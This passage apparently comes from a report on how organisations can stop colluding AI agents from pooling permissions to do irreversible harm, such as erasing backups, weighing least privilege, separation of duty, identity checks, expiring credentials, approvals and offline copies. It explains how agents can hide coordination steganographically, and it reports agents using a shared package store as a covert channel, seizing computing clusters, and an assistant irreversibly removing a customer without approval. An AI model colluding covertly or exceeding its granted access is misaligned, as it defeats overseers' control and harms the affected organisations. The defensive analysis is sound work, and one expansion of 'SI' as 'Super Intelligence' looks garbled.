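Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that some coordination is undetectable because agents can embed it in exchanges that look benign even to someone who sees every message. The mathematics of perfectly secure steganography supports this claim. Few real coalitions are likely to hide that well, but an organisation can't know that it faces only coalitions that it can detect, so it shouldn't rely on detection alone to prevent anything it could never undo.

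The argument also assumes that hidden agents can do only what their pooled permissions allow. This is true if the organisation knows all the rules and its software enforces them. But an exploit gives an agent access that no administrator granted, so the defence has to include patching.

Finally, the organisation must be able to limit the pooled permissions without knowing who belongs to the coalition. Let *r*(*f*) be the smallest number of identities whose permissions together allow a harmful act *f*:

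$$r(f) = \min\Big\{|G| : f \in \mathrm{cl}\Big(\bigcup_{i \in G} A_i\Big)\Big\}$$

An administrator can calculate this from the permissions alone. In the backup example, *r*(*f*) is 3 because erasing the backups requires an administrator's account, a network path to the vault and a second person's approval. A coalition that controls fewer than three identities cannot erase them. The organisation can limit the harm by keeping *r*(*f*) above the number of identities an attacker could plausibly control.

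How much protection this gives depends on how many accounts have each permission. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any given account, independently of the others. If only one account has each of the three permissions, the attacker has a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting them all. If ten accounts can administer the backup system, five others have a path to the vault and 20 others can obtain approval, the chance of getting at least one of each is

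$$(1-0.95^{10})(1-0.95^{5})(1-0.95^{20}) \approx 5.8\%$$

With two accounts in each group, it falls to about 1 in 1,100. Requiring three people is a weak safeguard if dozens of accounts can fill the roles.

### What limits cost

Agents are useful because they have access, and every limit takes some of it away. There is little direct evidence on how much this reduces their usefulness. A rule that gave each agent only one capability would disrupt the 42.6% of tasks in Spera's sample that needed several at once. A company needs to separate only the combinations that lead to serious harm, so it should disrupt far fewer tasks, but how many can't be estimated from this figure.

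Official advice favours strict limits on agents, even if this makes them much less useful. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It puts resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, but doesn't estimate how much useful work organisations would lose. A company whose agents already administer its servers would have to give up much of the work it bought them to do.

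It is also hard to know in advance what access an agent will need. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. An agent with too few permissions fails or keeps asking for more, but permissions wide enough to cover everything it might need limit very little.

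NIST's *Back to the Future* warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many approval requests grant them without thinking. The post compares this with attackers who send a user login prompts until the user accepts one, but it has no measurements for agents. Checking requests also takes staff time. Suppose 100 agents each take 500 actions a day. If 1% of those actions need approval and each check takes two minutes, staff face 500 requests and nearly 17 hours of work a day. If only ten irreversible actions a day need approval, the work takes 20 minutes.

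An inconvenient limit can make a company less safe if people work around it. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own credentials because it is convenient, which leaves the company unable to tell the agent from its user. Such drawbacks are a strong argument against strict limits on everything agents do, but a much weaker one against strict limits on the few actions a company could not reverse.

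### Three older rules

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. For the backups, this means removing the administrator's role from people who no longer use it and closing the monitoring machine's path to the vault if monitoring can work without it. Each removal leaves a coalition with fewer ways to assemble the access it needs.

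The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments under the agent's name. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

Least privilege can't stop three agents that each need their one permission.

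Saltzer and Schroeder's related principle of least common mechanism is to minimise what different users share, because anything shared can carry information between them. Sharing less makes it harder for a coalition of agents to divide its work. OpenAI's agents used a shared store of software packages as a message board, and separate stores would have removed that channel. But an honest team may also need a shared workspace, as the agents that built Carlini's compiler did.

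*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) combines separation of duty, the division of a sensitive act among several people, with a rule that users may change important data only through certified programs. The system records which user may run which program on which data, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. In the backup example, a copy could be erased only through a deletion program that requires one person's request and another's approval. This would keep *r*(*f*) from falling to 1, even if somebody gave an administrator too many other rights.

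Clark and Wilson considered this rule very effective against fraud in practice, but recognised that collusion defeats it. They suggested choosing the participants at random, so that conspirators could succeed only by luck. A coalition that controls one of 20 approvers always succeeds if it can choose who receives its request, but if the system chooses at random, the request reaches that approver only 5% of the time. If the coalition keeps trying, however, the chance that at least one request has reached its approver rises to 51% after 14 requests, so the company also has to investigate refusals.

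The Australian Signals Directorate adapts separation of duty to agents by giving them roles such as orchestrator, reader and actuator (the agent that carries out actions). It recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by agents is the weaker safeguard, because a coalition might control several of the approvers. Even honest approvers may all accept the same misleading request if they are copies of one model.

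The Chinese Wall rule makes future access depend on past access. Brewer and Nash designed it for consultants who advise competing companies (*The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, 1989). It puts competitors in the same conflict class. A consultant may start with any company in the class, but after reading that company's files may not read a competitor's. A company could treat the three permissions for erasing backups as a conflict class, so that an agent that had used one could never receive either of the others, however long it waited.

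Brewer and Nash also restricted writing, because a consultant could otherwise copy secrets to a file that someone else could read. Under their rule, a consultant who can read confidential files from both a bank and an oil company may not write to either company's files. The same restriction would stop two agents from exporting customer records through a shared folder, but it would also stop a lot of ordinary work, so a company would probably have to apply it only to its most sensitive data.

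### One coalition with several identities

All three rules can fail when a coalition has several identities, because the system treats the agents as unrelated. In the backup attack, each agent can have the minimum access for its job, perform a separate duty and have a history that breaks no wall. If one person can create agents freely, requiring three identities does not stop that person.

The repair is to count the people responsible for agents as well as the agents. For every person *p* and every forbidden act *f*, the combined permissions of all that person's agents should be insufficient:

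$$f \notin \mathrm{cl}\Big(\bigcup_{i:\,\mathrm{owner}(i)=p} A_i\Big)$$

The calculation should also include the person's own permissions. A Chinese Wall would likewise keep one history for each person, so once one of Alice's agents had used the administrator's account, none of her other agents could connect to the vault.

Official guidance covers much of what this check requires. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a cryptographic identity for each agent and a trusted registry that records its authorised roles. Systems should refuse any agent that isn't in the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running.

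Agents that start sub-agents should also be limited to giving them rights they already have themselves, so that a parent can't extend its reach by creating more sub-agents. NIST points to transaction tokens, a specification still under development that could help to narrow authorisation at each step of delegation. The Australian Signals Directorate would forbid agents to change their own privileges. It would also forbid them to delegate without approval, unless the grant has an expiry time and a record of who gave what to whom. These records matter when two parents each give a right to the same sub-agent, which could then do something neither parent could do alone.

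The check is also cheap. A company with 100 agents and 30 responsible people needs only 30 closure calculations for each list of rules.

But agents with different owners can still form a coalition. An attacker might subvert three people's agents with the same malicious document or through one compromised tool. The company could repeat the calculation for every tool, data source and model that several agents share. Twelve such components would bring the total to only 42 calculations. The results would show which single compromise could give an attacker all three permissions, but they would miss a coalition whose members share no owner or component.

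Identifiers also help only where an organisation can require them. Booth and colleagues' initial project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. NIST notes that companies have little control over the identities of consumers' agents and may struggle to tell an agent from a person, especially when the person has shared a password. An intruder with three employees' passwords would pass the identity check as three people.

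The standards are unfinished too. Booth and colleagues ask for public comment on how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it, and on whether a user is entitled to see the combined result. These questions are close to the problem of assembled access. The project is still collecting comments, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), a project page from NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for the work.

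### Expiring credentials and divided networks

Short-lived credentials make it harder to hold every permission at once. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, and fresh proof of identity before each privileged action. It also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. In the backup example, the administrator's role might expire after one maintenance task, and the approval after one named deletion.

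Expiry gives little protection if permissions renew automatically. In the earlier decay model, if each permission lasts a day on average but the agents can regain a lost one in an hour, they would have all three 88% of the time. Renewal should therefore require something the agents can't supply themselves, such as a new task from a person. Permissions also have to last for much less time than the attack takes. Credentials that last a day would have outlasted the six-hour credential theft that Google reported and the 13 hours in which OpenAI's agents gained control of several Hugging Face clusters.

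Many tokens work for anyone who has a copy. NIST recommends tying a token to its rightful holder, who must prove possession of a secret key to use it. If one agent posted such a token on a message board, the others couldn't use it without the key, but they could still ask the first agent to act for them.

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the connections between them. SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises denying agents' network connections by default and allowing only those they need. The backup vault could fetch copies itself and refuse all incoming connections. An agent on the monitoring machine could then not reach the vault, but staff would need another way to check that it was working.

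Segmentation fails if the separate parts share a service that agents can misuse, as OpenAI's agents misused their package store. The NCSC published its advice on August 20, after several incidents with AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this advice.

### Delays, approvals and offline copies

The harmful step is a company's last chance to stop a staged attack, and it may be the only conspicuous step. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval before agents delete critical records, reset systems or send data out of the network. System designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt itself. A person should also approve any request to delete logs, to protect the evidence of earlier steps.

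A minor case from August shows why reversibility is a sensible test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that, without the user's approval, booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't reverse the removal. A rule requiring approval for irreversible changes could have caught the removal without interrupting every booking.

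Approval is weaker when the approver sees only one step. In the backup example, the request should show the colleague that the deletion is permanent, which account will carry it out, how recently that account gained its role and whether another backup exists. The colleague can then judge the steps together, as long as the agents can't alter this information.

A delay gives other people time to object. Suppose a company delays permanent deletions by 14 days, and its chance of discovering an intruder is the same every day. With the 14-day median dwell time in Mandiant's latest figures, the company would have an even chance of discovering the intruder before the deletion. With the 122-day median for espionage, the chance would be only about 8%. Notifying every backup administrator of the pending deletion should improve these odds, because the request would reveal the agents' aim. Delays suit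 deletions and payments, but they are much less useful against the theft of data that staff need to read immediately.

The NCSC also recommends an emergency shutdown for agents, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Against a coalition, it would have to stop all the agents that share an owner or a tool at the same time. A shutdown depends on somebody noticing the attack, so it can only supplement limits set in advance.

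An offline backup needs no such warning, because agents cannot erase a disconnected disk in a locked room with any combination of passwords, network paths and electronic approvals. They would need a person to connect the disk or destroy it. This is the surest protection against the attack in the example, and it works even if every other limit fails.

An offline copy does not prevent theft, however, and a company that makes one each week can lose up to a week's data. The copies may also contain damage that the agents have already done. If the company keeps eight weekly copies, an intruder who has been quietly altering records for 122 days could have corrupted all of them. Keeping a few much older copies and testing whether they can be restored would reduce this risk.

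### Fast patching

Patching removes attack steps that depend on a known software flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC's December 1 advice is for organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. The advice followed AISI's Zero Energy results. The NCSC post itself, Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), argues that progress in AI models changes the risk for all organisations.

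Evidence from recent attacks supports basic precautions of this kind. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that agents had exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agency also considers current attack frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be. Its finding is therefore good evidence about current attacks but weak evidence about groups of agents that work together patiently.

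The number of patches is a practical problem. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The Record reports that the NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to software of every kind.

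Installing updates quickly also carries a risk, because an update can itself contain a backdoor, as SolarWinds' did. Organisations that wait for stable versions may avoid it, as most did with XZ Utils. A company could reasonably install fixes for exposed, exploitable flaws within hours and delay non-urgent updates, though neither policy would stop agents that log in with valid passwords.

### Limits on the models themselves

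AI companies can also restrict access to the models most capable of carrying out attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software under Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Access is now broader, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

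This arrangement makes the most dangerous work harder for most users. It can't stop someone who steals an approved organisation's access or applies under false pretences. Fable's safeguards are also unlikely to detect a staged attack if each agent asks for help with only one ordinary administrative task. Restrictions hinder some defenders too, as Hugging Face found.

Attackers have alternatives too. Martin reports that the NCSC attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to free attack frameworks, combined with either capable open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Restricted release, like monitoring by AI companies, therefore mainly delays attackers until open-weight models catch up.

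Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, by removing cyberattack material from its training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), but the score remained far above the previous model's 33%. Kimi's later results on AISI's ranges confirm that the filtered model was still a very capable attacker.

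Users who download a model's weights can simply remove its refusals, but to undo the filtering of its training data they would have to supply the missing knowledge through further training or documents. However, a model can learn to write code and administer servers from legitimate material, and those skills are enough for many steps of an intrusion. Removing exploit code from training also does little to limit orchestration, the ability that sets high-risk users apart in Anthropic's data.

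### How the measures compare

In the table, "strong" means the protection follows directly from how the measure works, "moderate" means experience with real attacks or fraud supports it, and "weak" means it rests mainly on official advice, calculations or a single test. A dash means the measure has little or no direct effect on that condition.

| Measure | Shared work | Staged | Waits for assembled access | Parts look ordinary | Evidence |
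|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | – | Removes some routes | Leaves fewer accounts with each permission | – | Moderate for known attacks, weak for quiet ones |
| Separation of duty | – | Adds a step | Requires more identities | – | Moderate for people, weak for agents |
| Chinese Wall | – | Blocks some later steps | Stops one identity from collecting everything | – | Strong for one identity, none for several |
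| Identifiers and checks on combined permissions | Links agents with one owner | – | Stops one owner's agents from collecting everything | Shows whose agents took each step | Weak |
| Short-lived credentials | Limits sharing if tied to their holder | Forces agents to repeat steps | Makes permissions harder to hold together | Creates more requests to examine | Weak |
| Network segmentation | Closes some channels | Blocks some movement | Removes network paths | – | Weak; OpenAI's isolation failed |
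| Delays and human approval | – | Slows the last step | Adds a permission | Shows the harmful act to a person | Weak |
| Offline backups | – | – | Puts one copy beyond electronic access | – | Strong against erasure, none against theft |
| Fast patching | – | Removes steps that use known flaws | Closes some routes to permissions | – | Moderate for known attacks, weak for quiet ones |
| Restricted release | Limits the skill of each agent | Makes difficult steps harder | – | – | Weak, and the effect is temporary |
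| Filtered training | – | Makes some technical steps harder | – | – | Weak; one test showed a modest fall in skill |
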